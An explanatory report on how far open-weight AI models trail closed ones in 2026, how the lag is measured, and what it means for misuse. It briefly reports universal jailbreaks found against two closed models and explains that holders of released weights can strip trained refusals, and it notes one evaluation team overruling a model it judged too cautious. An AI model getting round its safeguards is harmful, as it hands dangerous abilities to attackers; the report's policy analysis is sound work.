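# How far open-weight AI models lag behind closed ones, and what the gap means for misuse

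## What is the gap, and why might it protect people?

An open-weight model is an AI model that anyone can download, run and modify, because its developer has released its weights, the numbers it learned in training. A closed model's weights stay with its developer, and people use the model through a website, an app or a programming interface (API) that the developer controls. The most capable models have usually been closed, and open-weight models have matched them later. In 2026 the lag has been roughly four to seven months, depending on the ability measured, according to *Open-weight models*, a running collection of measurements by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress.

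The gap matters mostly because of misuse. A model that can find software flaws helps both the people who fix them and the people who exploit them. A model that knows a lot of biology could help a vaccine laboratory or someone planning an attack. If such abilities appear first in closed models, the developer decides for some months who may use them and for what. How long this period lasts and whether it helps defenders are separate questions.

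### Weights and who publishes them

A language model turns text into numbers, puts them through a long series of multiplications and additions, and turns the result back into text. The weights are the numbers it multiplies by. Training adjusts them over an enormous number of examples until the outputs are close to what the developer wants. Releasing the weights matters because anyone who has them can adapt the model with far less skill, money and computing power than training a new one would take, according to a 2024 report by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA).

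"Open-weight" is a narrower term than "open source". Most developers who publish weights keep their training data and code private, and some attach licences that restrict use. These differences hardly matter for misuse, since the weights alone are enough to run the model.

As of late 2026, the leading closed developers are the US companies Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, while most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, names GLM 5.3 from Z.ai, Kimi K3 from Moonshot AI, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Alibaba's Qwen3.8. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) adds the developers Tencent, Xiaomi and MiniMax. Some companies have released both kinds of model. Epoch AI's records show that OpenAI and Google have published the weights of some smaller models, that Alibaba keeps Qwen3-Max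 behind an API, and that Meta, which had published its Llama models, released Muse Spark in April 2026 only through an API.

### What a developer gives up on release

Every request to a closed model passes through computers that the developer controls or supervises, so the developer can act against misuse at any time. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models for dangerous abilities. The table lists the options that a developer permanently loses by publishing weights, as described in AISI's July 2026 paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber*.

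| Safeguard | With a closed model | Once the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Filters | Software checks requests and answers and blocks dangerous ones | People who run the model themselves can leave the filter out |
| Monitoring | The developer looks for patterns of abuse | The developer cannot see private use |
| Control of access | The developer can vet users, limit them and ban them | Nobody needs an account |
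| Repair | The developer fixes a weakness once, for all users | Old copies keep the weakness unless their owners update them |
| Withdrawal | The developer can switch the model off | Existing copies go on working |

Refusals that the developer trained into the model remain in the released weights, but anyone who has the weights can remove them. An open-weight developer can also add filters and monitoring to a version that it hosts itself. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* points out, in the case of Z.ai, that those protections no longer apply when someone runs the weights on other hardware.

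No one can undo a release, either. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review with contributions from more than 100 experts, notes that hosting sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can take a model down. This deters many casual users, but people who kept a copy can still run it or post it elsewhere. Some developers have given up even that control. NTIA cites the French company Mistral AI, which published its Mixtral 8x7B model over BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol that no single party can shut off.

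*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) calls release "one-directional" because a company can publish a closed model's weights at any time but cannot take them back. Precautions therefore have to come before publication. According to the framework, Z.ai first let vetted security partners test GLM-5.3 in controlled settings, then widened access and offered an API, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Z.ai co-wrote the framework, so this is partly the company's description of its own conduct. A staged release like this gives defenders a head start on an open-weight model too, but only if the developer chooses to do it.

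The size of the largest models limits who can use them. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters (individual weights), according to Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026). At one byte each, they would take up 2.8 terabytes, far more than a home computer's memory can hold. Tse and colleagues therefore expect misuse of frontier open-weight models to be concentrated among well-resourced actors. They also explain that one expert team can strip the safeguards from a model and republish it for people who lack the skill to do so themselves. Those people would still need the hardware, or the money to rent it.

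### What open weights are good for

A hospital or a bank can run a downloaded model on its own machines without sending records to an outside company. *The Governance Gap in Open-Weight AI and What to Do About It* (Maor, 2026) lists privacy, lower cost and greater control among the reasons organisations are adopting such models. Customers who don't host a model themselves can also save a lot of money. Xinhua reported that using Kimi K3 through Moonshot's API cost a third as much as using Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's leading public model in July 2026. Axios found that the five most used models that month on OpenRouter, a marketplace offering software developers hundreds of models, were all Chinese and open-weight.

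Independence from a provider also has value. A company can change or retire a closed model while customers depend on it, and a government can step in. The US government abruptly withdrew Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models about a month before Kimi K3 appeared, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese start-up Moonshot unveils 'world's largest' open AI model Kimi K3* (2026). The power to withdraw a model, listed as a safeguard in the table above, is also a business risk for customers of closed models because they have no copy to fall back on.

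Open weights also let outsiders adapt a model to a minority language or a specialised job that its developer had no reason to support, and let defenders examine software with a model that runs on their own systems. Some safety research is impossible without direct access to the weights, including interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. AISI says that some of its transparency team's work depends on open models. The essay *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released* gives this benefit unusual weight. Its author worries most about extremely powerful AI systems escaping human control, and argues that open weights can lower that risk by speeding up safety research and making the public more aware of what AI can do. On that view, some added danger of misuse in the near term might be worth accepting.

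Developers have their own reasons for releasing model weights. Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 because it lacked the computing capacity to meet demand. Krywko (2026), in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, explains that releasing the weights makes commercial sense in that situation because other companies can then host the model, which spreads it much further than Moonshot could have alone.

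Bengio and colleagues judge that these benefits may well outweigh the added risk for models too weak to be dangerous, depending on how much risk decision-makers will tolerate. The judgment is harder for the few open-weight models near the frontier, the highest level of capability any model has reached.

### Lag, score gap and two frontiers

There are two ways to measure how far open-weight models trail closed ones. The lag is the number of months between a closed model reaching a given level of ability and an open-weight model reaching the same level. The score gap is the difference in score between the best closed model and the best open-weight model on the same day.

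Suppose a closed developer releases a model that scores 60 out of 100 on a test in January and another that scores 80 in July, and an open-weight model scores 60 in August. The lag is seven months, from January to August, and the score gap in August is 20 points. If the July model had scored only 65, the lag would still be seven months, but the score gap would be 5 points. A short lag can therefore go with a wide score gap when closed models improve quickly, and a long lag with a narrow gap when they improve slowly. For general ability, Epoch AI reports an average lag of four months and an average score gap of 8 points for January to May 2026, on an index that combines many tests. Eight points is about the distance from OpenAI's GPT-5 to its GPT-5.5. The lag is more useful to anyone who needs time to prepare, while the score gap is a better guide to what an attacker with an open-weight model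 lacks today.

The lag and the score gap both depend on whether one counts closed models before their release. Suppose the developer in the example had finished its 60-point model in October and used it internally until January. Counting from October, the lag is ten months. If the developer also has an unreleased model that scores 90 by August, the score gap is 30 points. Nearly all published measurements use the public frontier, which is the best that released models can do, because outsiders can seldom test unreleased ones.

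The models that laboratories hold back can be well ahead of the ones they release. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it already had another model that had performed at gold-medal level in a leading mathematics competition. *The Hidden AI Frontier*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, noted that the public would not get that model for months. *Model access for third parties*, an essay on who gets to use the best models, ranks the likely causes of such a difference by severity. The most severe is that laboratories don't release their best models at all, or share them with only a few partners, and the second is the delay between finishing a model and deploying it. The main example from 2026 is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic withheld from the public and offered to selected defenders through a programme named Project Glasswing.

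### The protective argument

AISI says the gap gives defenders who can use the best closed models time to prepare before the same abilities may become available without the same safeguards. This argument has five premises.

1. Dangerous abilities appear first in closed models.
2. Access controls on those models mostly hold, so few attackers can use the abilities in the meantime.
3. Defenders get early access.
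4. Defenders can use the time to reduce the harm that the abilities would do.
5. Open-weight models with the same abilities arrive later, and late enough for that work to make a difference.

Each premise can fail, and the sections that follow test them.

The record so far supports the argument's assumption that closed models reach new capabilities first. AISI has tracked hacking ability since 2023, and closed models have led its tests throughout. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out in June 2026, but still significantly weaker than the strongest closed US models. However, this order depends on which companies lead and what they choose to publish. A leading developer could decide to publish its models' weights, or an open-weight developer could take the lead.

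Access controls can be bypassed. Researchers at Far.ai, a nonprofit, tested two closed models, Gemini 3.1 Pro from Google and Grok 4.5 from xAI, and discovered hundreds of universal jailbreaks, according to The Next Web. These are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards across many kinds of request. The developer of a closed model can fix such flaws later, which is an advantage if it learns of them in time. Theft of the weights would be worse, because the thief would have the strongest model without any controls. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of such theft as of December 2025, though they cite research suggesting that AI data centres may not withstand the most capable attackers.

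Weak controls on closed models also undercut the case for withholding weights. NTIA recommends judging an open release by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to what closed models and other technologies already pose. If attackers can readily misuse a closed model, an open-weight model of equal ability adds less risk. It still adds some, because the closed model's developer can catch and ban people who misuse it. Bengio and colleagues also warn that small additions from successive releases can accumulate.

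Keeping a model closed does not by itself give defenders early access, since the developer may withhold it from everyone. *Beware delaying public deployment*, a 2026 essay, argues that a large difference between internal and public models makes AI more likely to outpace society's ability to understand it and react. Trusted access is an attempt to avoid this problem by giving a capable model to vetted users, such as security teams. It helps the organisations that pass the vetting, but others benefit only to the extent that they receive the resulting fixes.

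How defenders can use the time depends on the harm. In software, they can look for vulnerabilities (flaws an attacker could abuse) and issue patches to fix them. Security researchers in WNYC's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* think that companies that use closed models for this work may keep an edge over attackers who use open ones. Biology has no equivalent of a patch a vendor can send out overnight. Bengio and colleagues list measures such as screening orders for synthetic DNA and stockpiling vaccines, but found little concrete evidence of how well most such measures work against risks from AI.

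Defenders' preparation time can also be longer or shorter than the lag. It starts when defenders get an ability and ends when attackers get it without safeguards. If the developer in the invented example had given defenders its 60-point model in November, two months before the public release, they would have had nine months until the open-weight model arrived in August. If defenders had waited for the January release and a thief had taken the weights in March, they would have had two months.

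## How far behind are open-weight models overall?

Most estimates for 2026 put open-weight models three to eight months behind closed ones in general ability. Much of that spread comes from differences in measurement. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released on 24 April 2026, was about two months behind by one calculation and about eight by another. The calculations used different tests, and the model did far better on some than on others.

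All the estimates start from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that evaluators give to many models. Each benchmark covers a narrow skill, and it stops separating models once the best ones solve nearly all of its tasks. Tracking general ability over time therefore requires combining several benchmarks, and there is more than one reasonable way to do that.

### What counts as catching up

Epoch AI combines benchmark results into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which gives each model a single score. Its estimate of a four-month lag covers 1 January to 28 May 2026. For every day in that period, its researchers went through the same steps:

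1. Find the open-weight model with the highest ECI score among those available by that day.
2. List the models that held the record on each earlier date.
3. Find the most recent date on which the record holder was not significantly better than the open-weight model.
4. Count the days since that date.

The lag is the average of the daily counts. It depends heavily on what "significantly" means in the third step. An ECI score is an estimate, and a different set of benchmark results would change it slightly. To see how much it might vary, Epoch's researchers draw scores at random from the ones they have, putting each back after drawing it, so that some appear more than once and others not at all. They refit the whole index to each redrawn set, called a bootstrap sample. If the open-weight model beats the old record holder in at least 5% of the samples, it counts as having plausibly caught up.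 The researchers compare the two models within the same sample because an unusual draw can move both scores in the same direction.

This rule favours open-weight models, because one can score below the closed model in 95 samples out of 100 and still count as having caught up. It also favours models with few test results, whose scores vary most from one sample to the next. Under a stricter rule, which requires the best estimate of the open-weight model's score to be higher than the closed model's, the average lag is six months, two months longer for the same models and test results.

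The score gap is just the difference between two scores, so calculating it requires no such rule. The gap averages 8 points, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11.

### One model as an example

Moonshot AI released Kimi K2.6, which scores 151.60 on the ECI, on 20 April 2026. The best closed model available that day, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro, scores 157.73, which is 6.1 points higher. Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scores 159.35, and the gap widened to almost 7.8 points.

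The first closed model to score above Kimi K2.6's 151.60 was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 153.45 and came out on 18 November 2025. The best model before it, GPT-5 Pro from October, had scored only 150.21. Kimi K2.6 was therefore 153 days, or five months, behind.

The lag depends on the day it is measured. On 19 April, no open-weight model with an ECI score had matched GPT-5, released on 7 August 2025, so the lag was more than eight months. Kimi K2.6 cut it to five months the next day. The lag then grew by a day each day, and by 28 May it was back above six months because no open-weight model in Epoch AI's records had beaten Kimi K2.6. An estimate based only on release days measures the lag just after it has shrunk, while an average over all days also counts the time between releases.

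These figures use the stricter rule. Under the 5% rule, Kimi K2.6 might also count as level with GPT-5.2 Pro, which scored 154.19 and came out on 11 December 2025. Kimi K2.6's likely range of 148.44 to 159.28 overlaps widely with GPT-5.2 Pro's range of 150.15 to 162.75. If Kimi K2.6 scored higher in one sample out of twenty, its lag would shrink by at least three weeks.

### Estimating ability from individual tasks

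CAISI, the US government centre, runs its own tests and finds longer lags. In its May evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) found the model about as capable as GPT-5, which was then about eight months old.

Its method comes from item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams. A student who gets half of a hard paper right may be stronger than one who gets most of an easy paper right, so a fair comparison has to estimate the difficulty of the questions along with the ability of the students. CAISI treats models as the students and benchmark tasks as the questions. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the probability that the model solves the task is

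p = 1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ))

A model solves a task half the time when its ability equals the task's difficulty. CAISI estimates the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results showing which models solved which tasks. The models don't all need to have taken the same tests, so CAISI can put old and new models on one scale.

CAISI then converts ability into points, with every 400 points multiplying the odds of solving a task by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, and GPT-5.5, released a day earlier, scored 1,260. The 460-point gap means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task are about 14 times those of DeepSeek V4 Pro. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time, the formula gives GPT-5.5 a success rate of 93%.

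In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) applied the same approach to the next leading open-weight model. CAISI found that GLM-5.2, released on 16 June 2026, was similar in overall ability to GPT-5.2, which was released about six months earlier, on 11 December 2025.

The two results don't establish that open-weight models gained two months between April and June, because the tests changed and the results are not quite comparable. The May evaluation covered five fields, including abstract reasoning, but the July results include no test of it. The only benchmark listed for abstract reasoning in May was ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles on which DeepSeek V4 Pro did poorly, solving 46% against 63% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

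The same example shows a weakness in the weighting. CAISI gives each field equal weight, split equally among its benchmarks. ARC-AGI-2 therefore counted for about a fifth of DeepSeek V4 Pro's result, as much as three mathematics benchmarks together. DeepSeek V4 Pro beat Claude Opus 4.6 on all three. Readers who care about mathematics would rank the two models differently from readers who care about unfamiliar puzzles, and a single ability score hides that difference. CAISI chose this simple version of the theory, with one number per model and one per task, partly because it predicts results well.

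Outsiders also have trouble checking CAISI's work because it keeps some tasks private and, as of May, had not published a detailed description of PortBench, a software test it built. But it committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it could not pick the ones that made Chinese models look worst.

### Public tests and private tests

Evaluators use private tests mainly because developers can prepare for public ones. The questions may have been in a model's training data, or the developer may have adjusted the model until its scores on well-known benchmarks went up. DeepSeek's technical report compared V4 Pro with US models on benchmarks the company chose. On those, according to CAISI, V4 Pro roughly matched Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. On CAISI's own selection, which includes private tests, it lagged by about eight months.

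CAISI's July results show that the gap can be uneven. The table compares GLM-5.2 with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic withheld from the public.

| Benchmark | What the model has to do | Tasks | GLM-5.2 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMT 2025 | Advanced high-school mathematics | Public | 97.8% | 95.0% |
| GPQA Diamond | Multiple-choice science questions at graduate level | Public | 91.4% | 92.9% |
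| FrontierScience | Science olympiad problems | Public | 74.5% | 83.0% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fix reported faults in real software | Public | 75.3% | 89.6% |
| PortBench | Rewrite a working program in another programming language | Private | 41.7% | 80.1% |

On the science questions in GPQA Diamond, the two models are 1.5 points apart, which is within the margin of error. On PortBench, Mythos Preview scores almost twice as high as the open-weight model. Someone who saw only the GPQA Diamond scores would think an open-weight model had caught up with one of the strongest models.

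Privacy is only part of the explanation. Both models score near the maximum in mathematics and on GPQA Diamond, so those tests could hardly show a difference between them. PortBench tasks are also much longer than multiple-choice questions, because the model has to write a whole program that passes hidden tests. Closed models vary widely on PortBench too, with GPT-5.5 reaching 78.0% and Claude Opus 4.8 only 60.7%. Still, CAISI found GLM-5.2 significantly weaker on PortBench than the older Claude Opus 4.6, while Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding.

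A broader comparison, *How far behind are open models?* (2026), supports this. It covers eight private and nine public benchmarks and comes from the team that runs WeirdML, a private test of machine-learning programming. The team set thresholds on each benchmark, usually at every 5% of the maximum score, and measured the time between the first closed model and the first open-weight model crossing each one. About 110 such measurements gave a lag of 8 to 10 months on private benchmarks and 4 to 6 months on public ones.

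These figures somewhat overstate how far the best open-weight model trails closed ones. A new model can cross several thresholds at once, and all of them count, even those that closed models passed long ago. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 produced a lag of about ten months at one threshold on ARC-AGI-2, although the team accepts that the model was not that far behind. Epoch AI's method avoids this problem by using only the highest level that the open-weight model has reached. But the problem applies equally to public and private benchmarks, so it cannot explain why the lag on private ones is almost twice as long.

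In October, the company Artificial Analysis provided another test of the same point with version 5 of its Intelligence Index, a weighted combination of benchmark scores. The new version moved most of the weight to tests with private tasks or answers (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot's newest model, had scored 55 on the previous version, according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, and scored 46 on the new one. The top score stayed at about 58, so the gap between Kimi K3.1 Pro and the best closed model grew from 3 points to 12.

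The company also changed the subjects and difficulty of the tests, so secrecy may not account for all nine points. The widest differences were on HLE-Diamond, a revised set of expert questions, and Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of scientific research tasks. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 37% on HLE-Diamond, compared with 68% for Claude Opus 5.5, and 34% on Terminal-Bench-Science, compared with 63% for GPT-6 Astra. But it had the highest score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test kept from the old version.

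### Shorter estimates, and the newest ones

The shortest estimates come from older versions of that index or from a related one. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) took the scores of 324 open-weight models from Artificial Analysis on 17 June and picked out the 23 that set a new open-weight record. It measured each model's lag as the time between its release and the earliest release of a closed model that scored at least as high. GLM-5.2 was 3.4 months behind, level with GPT-5.4. DeepSeek V4 Pro was 2.2 months behind, level with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

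CAISI had put the same two models six and eight months behind. Its estimates must differ from yaroslavvb's because of the choice of tests, how the evaluators ran them or how they combined the results. Neither a lenient definition of catching up nor a different start date explains the difference, since yaroslavvb requires the open-weight model to match the closed model's score outright and both calculations start from the open-weight model's release.

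Despite its short lag, GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the index, 9 points below Claude Fable 5 (60), the best closed model at the time.

The most recent estimate, from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), put the lag at 93 days on 3 December 2026. It used the Progress Index, which Artificial Analysis launched in October to compare models over long periods on one scale. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days before Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November. The lag grew from 64 to 93 days because no better open-weight model became available. Anthropic had meanwhile released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 368. The earlier Kimi K3 had lagged by 95 days at its release.

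Raschka also measured the leading US open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, which was 175 days behind when Amazon released its weights on 1 December. That is almost three times the lag of Kimi K3.1 Pro on its release day. The difference matters to organisations that cannot or will not use Chinese models, but it matters less for misuse because an attacker can download whichever model is best.

For misuse, the lag should be measured up to the date the weights become public, which can be some time after the model's launch. Moonshot offered Kimi K3.1 Pro as a hosted service in October but didn't release the weights until November. When Artificial Analysis published its new index on 27 October, the best models that people could download were DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3. Both scored 32, 26 points behind the leader and below Claude Haiku 5.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models.

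Users were less impressed with Kimi K3.1 Pro than its headline scores would suggest. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro, the new cyber reality, and Muse musings*, a podcast with the model evaluator Florian Brand, Lambert (2026) described the early reactions he had collected as mixed. He found the scores on the older Artificial Analysis index surprisingly high, and pointed out that results further down Moonshot's announcement were much less even. Impressions from the first week after release are weak evidence, but they fit the drop in the model's score when the tests changed.

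### Which way the errors run

Tuning models to public benchmarks makes the lag look shorter than it is. Epoch AI acknowledges this about its own estimate, noting that open-weight models tend to do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks. The WeirdML team suspects that private benchmarks also understate the lag, because all developers train on the kinds of task that are easy to mark automatically. The large closed developers have more business customers and more varied data, so their advantage in everyday work may be greater than any benchmark shows. The team calls this speculation, and nobody has measured the lag on a broad sample of everyday work.

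Leaving out unreleased models may also make the measured lag shorter than the real one. Epoch AI can score a model only if enough public results exist for it, and Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. The size of this error is unknown.

Other errors make the lag look longer than it is. A model performs at its best only with the right instructions and settings, and evaluators may know less about which ones suit an unfamiliar open-weight model. CAISI used a special prompt from Z.ai when it tested GLM-5.2 in mathematics, and found that scores were 5 to 10% lower without it. The service that runs a model can also lower its scores. Evaluators who want to keep their questions secret often avoid the Chinese developers' own services and run the models through other companies, and *How far behind are open models?* warns that those companies'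 versions are sometimes slightly faulty. CAISI avoided this problem by hosting the models itself and checking that it could reproduce some of the developers' published scores.

Changing a model's effort setting can shift its score by more than the gap between open and closed models. In October, Artificial Analysis gave Claude Opus 5.5 a score of 58 at its highest effort setting and 35 at its lowest, which cost a tenth as much per task. At the lowest setting, it would have ranked well below Kimi K3.1 Pro. Comparisons at maximum effort show what models can do with a large budget, but the ranking might differ for an attacker or a hospital with little money.

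Closed models can also have an unfair advantage on tests that are supposed to be private. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, a collection of hard mathematics problems, and has access to most of them. ARC-AGI-2's puzzles pass through closed developers' servers every time someone tests their models. If either kind of exposure raised closed models' scores, they would have crossed the thresholds too early, and the measured lag would be too long. This particularly weakens the 8-to-10-month estimate, which relies on eight private benchmarks, including these two.

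Estimates of the lag depend on identifying the first closed model to reach a given score, but evaluators don't test every model. Missing an early closed model makes the lag look too short, and missing an early open-weight one makes it look too long. For example, DeepSeek V4 Pro has no ECI score, so it cannot shorten Epoch AI's estimate. The WeirdML team asked Claude Opus 4.7 to judge whether each gap in the data was likely to matter, and overruled it where they thought it was too cautious. The first model to reach a score is also often one that had a lucky run, and closed models usually get more runs, which gives them more chances to reach it early.

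Even with complete data, the estimated lag changes in jumps, because closed developers release a record-breaking model only every month or two. If Kimi K2.6 had scored 150.1 instead of 151.6, the first closed model ahead of it would have been GPT-5 Pro, and the lag would have been 6.4 months. If it had scored 153.5, that model would have been GPT-5.2, and the lag 4.3 months. Both scores are well within the likely range for Kimi K2.6.

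## Why is there a gap, and how has it changed?

Open-weight models took more than a year to match OpenAI's GPT-4, which came out in March 2023. The lag fell around the start of 2025, and most estimates since then have put it between three and ten months. It shrinks when a strong open-weight model appears and grows until the next one. Closed developers stay ahead mainly because they have far more computing power, but within months rivals can copy much of what they discover.

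### The record since 2023

Epoch AI studied the question in 2024, using benchmark scores and training compute (the amount of calculation that goes into training a model) for hundreds of models dating back to 2018. It put the best open models about a year behind, TIME reported. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, from July 2024, had needed about 16 months to match the first version of GPT-4. The WeirdML team also found a delay of more than a year on its programming tasks, in *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*

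On other measures from the same summer, open and closed models look almost level. Epoch AI gives Llama 3.1 405B an ECI score of 128.1, six points above the June 2023 version of GPT-4 and less than half a point below GPT-4o, which was then ten weeks old. Llama's lag was therefore 16 months if counted from GPT-4, or ten weeks if counted from GPT-4o. The figures differ so much because the frontier had barely moved between those two models. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) explains that OpenAI had spent that time making GPT-4 cheaper and faster.

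OpenAI opened a new gap in September 2024 with o1-preview, a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. Its successor, o1, beat the best open-weight model of the time, Microsoft's Phi-4, by 20 percentage points on the science questions in GPQA Diamond and by 29 on a set of hard mathematics problems, according to Epoch AI. DeepSeek published the weights of its reasoning model, R1, on 20 January 2025. *How far behind are open models?* reports that R1 matched o1-preview on several benchmarks, 4.3 months after o1-preview reached those levels. Cloutier and colleagues used other tests and found R1 still 12 points behind. By their count, open-weight models did not catch up until an updated R1 came out in May, 8.5 months after o1-preview.

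In October 2025, Epoch AI reported that open-weight models had lagged closed ones by an average of three months from 2023 to 2025, with an average gap of 7 points on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Evaluations that autumn by CAISI, part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), were less favourable to open-weight models. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that the best US model solved over 20% more software and hacking tasks than DeepSeek V3.1. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November, scored 93% on an advanced mathematics test, slightly above GPT-5. However, it fixed only 56% of the software faults in SWE-Bench Verified, against 67% for Claude Opus 4, which was released in May. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* judged the model a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1.

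Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer, has scores for all three years. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of AI, puts the best closed model's Arena lead at 174 points in May 2023, 7 in August 2024 and 49 in March 2026. The report also gives these leads as percentages (15.2%, 0.5% and 3.4%), which mean little because the scale has no natural zero. If Arena's points work like chess ratings, voters would have preferred the closed model 73% of the time in 2023, 51% in August 2024 and 57% in March 2026. Votes are an imperfect guide to ability because developers can tune a model to please Arena's users.

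### Why the trends disagree

Doubleword, an AI infrastructure company, calculated the lag on 18 benchmarks for its forecast, *Prediction*, and found almost no trend. The table shows its result alongside the others.

| Measure | Earlier figure | Later figure | Trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index (yaroslavvb) | 9.8 months, December 2024 | 3.4 months, June 2026 | Narrowing |
| Time to match the first closed model of an era (Cloutier and colleagues) | 8.5 months, May 2025 | 4.8 months, April 2026 | Narrowing |
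| ECI average (Epoch AI) | 3 months, 2023–2025 | 4 months, January–May 2026 | Little change |
| Average of 18 benchmarks (Doubleword) | Just under 5 months | Just under 5 months | Flat |
| 17 benchmarks (*How far behind are open models?*) | Lowest around January 2025 | 4–6 months on public tests, 8–10 on private ones, 2026 | Widening |
| Arena votes (Stanford HAI) | 7 points, August 2024 | 49 points, March 2026 | Widening |

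Some of the disagreement comes from different starting dates. The lag that yaroslavvb calculated peaked with DeepSeek V3 in December 2024 and has fallen since, while the lag that the WeirdML team calculated was lowest around the release of R1, less than a month later, and has risen since. The measures also give different results for V3 itself. On the Artificial Analysis index, it only matched Claude 3 Opus, which was almost ten months old. On the ECI, it beat the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and fell just short of o1-preview, which was three and a half months old.

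The measured gap also depends on which subjects are tested. Doubleword found that the lag in coding had shrunk from 15 months to one or two, while the lag on most other benchmarks had grown moderately. An index that weights coding heavily would therefore show open-weight models catching up, while one that gives it little weight might show them falling behind. Semafor reported that the gap is also narrowing on hacking tests.

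Cloutier and colleagues see a cycle in which a closed laboratory makes an advance, then others work out how it was done and catch up. They divide the history of language models into three such eras, and find that open-weight models took about half as long to catch up in each era as in the one before. But three eras are a small sample, and the team chose the eras, the models and the tests. Closed developers have also sped up, from releasing a new model every 120 days on average in the second era to every 51 days in the third. Counted in closed releases, open-weight models haven't caught up any faster, because the 8.5 months they took in the second era spanned about two releases and the 4.8 months they took in the third spanned about three.

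The evidence since early 2025 suggests that the gap has stayed within a range rather than steadily widening or narrowing. In the newsletter Interconnects, Lambert estimates that the gap is about six months and holding steady. Lambert is surprised that it isn't widening, because the three largest US laboratories have much more money, data and computing power.

### What keeps closed models ahead

Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Most of an AI company's computing budget goes on experiments, many of which lead nowhere, and only a small part goes on training the model that customers use. A company with a tenth of the budget can test fewer ideas, and has to test them at a smaller scale.

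US export controls limit Chinese developers' access to advanced chips, and Chinese chip makers are behind, too. Gradient Flow argues that the shortage slows the repeated experiments that produce much of the improvement in models. Companies can get around the controls to some extent by smuggling chips or renting them through cloud services abroad. Epoch AI's best guess is that the gap in capabilities has stayed fairly constant because the gap in computing power has, though it has good data only on computing power used for training, which is a small part of the total. It expects little narrowing before about 2028 because US companies are building enormous data centres. Z.ai's chief executive, Tang Jie, has said that the gap between US and Chinese AI may be widening.

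Closed developers fund this partly with revenue from customers. Cloutier and colleagues estimate that Anthropic added over $65 billion in annual recurring revenue between May 2025, when it released its coding agent Claude Code, and August 2026. Customers also supply data that helps developers find where a model fails. Gradient Flow sees a large US lead in coding agents that isn't shrinking, which is hard to reconcile with Doubleword's finding on coding benchmarks. Benchmarks may not measure something that users notice. Kimi K3 outscored Claude Fable 5 on Cloutier and colleagues' own tests, but they still preferred Fable 5 for their daily work.

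### How the others catch up

Finding a method that works takes far more resources than repeating it. A rival that knows which idea succeeded can skip many of the failed experiments, and sometimes knowing that a result is possible is enough. After OpenAI released o1, several laboratories built reasoning models within months, some with several times less training compute. Academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release, although little information about it was public.

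Researchers who change jobs take knowledge with them, for example from OpenAI to the French company Mistral AI. But researchers also move the other way, and the richest companies can outbid the rest. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about $350,000 a year, according to Epoch AI, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Published methods also help both sides, because closed developers can read their open rivals' papers and inspect their weights.

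Copying a closed model takes time even when the method is fully known. Epoch AI says a training run could plausibly take three months, so a company that perfectly understood a new closed model on its release day would still be about three months behind if it had to train its own from scratch.

A developer can save much of that time by starting from a model it already has. Developers first train a base model on a huge amount of text, then improve it through post-training, which teaches it to follow instructions, reason and use tools. DeepSeek made R1 by post-training V3. Epoch AI's estimates imply that this added about a fifth to the training compute, yet the May 2025 version of R1 scores seven ECI points higher than V3. That gain is as large as the average gap between open and closed models that year. Z.ai likewise kept GLM-5.2's base model when it made GLM-5.3.

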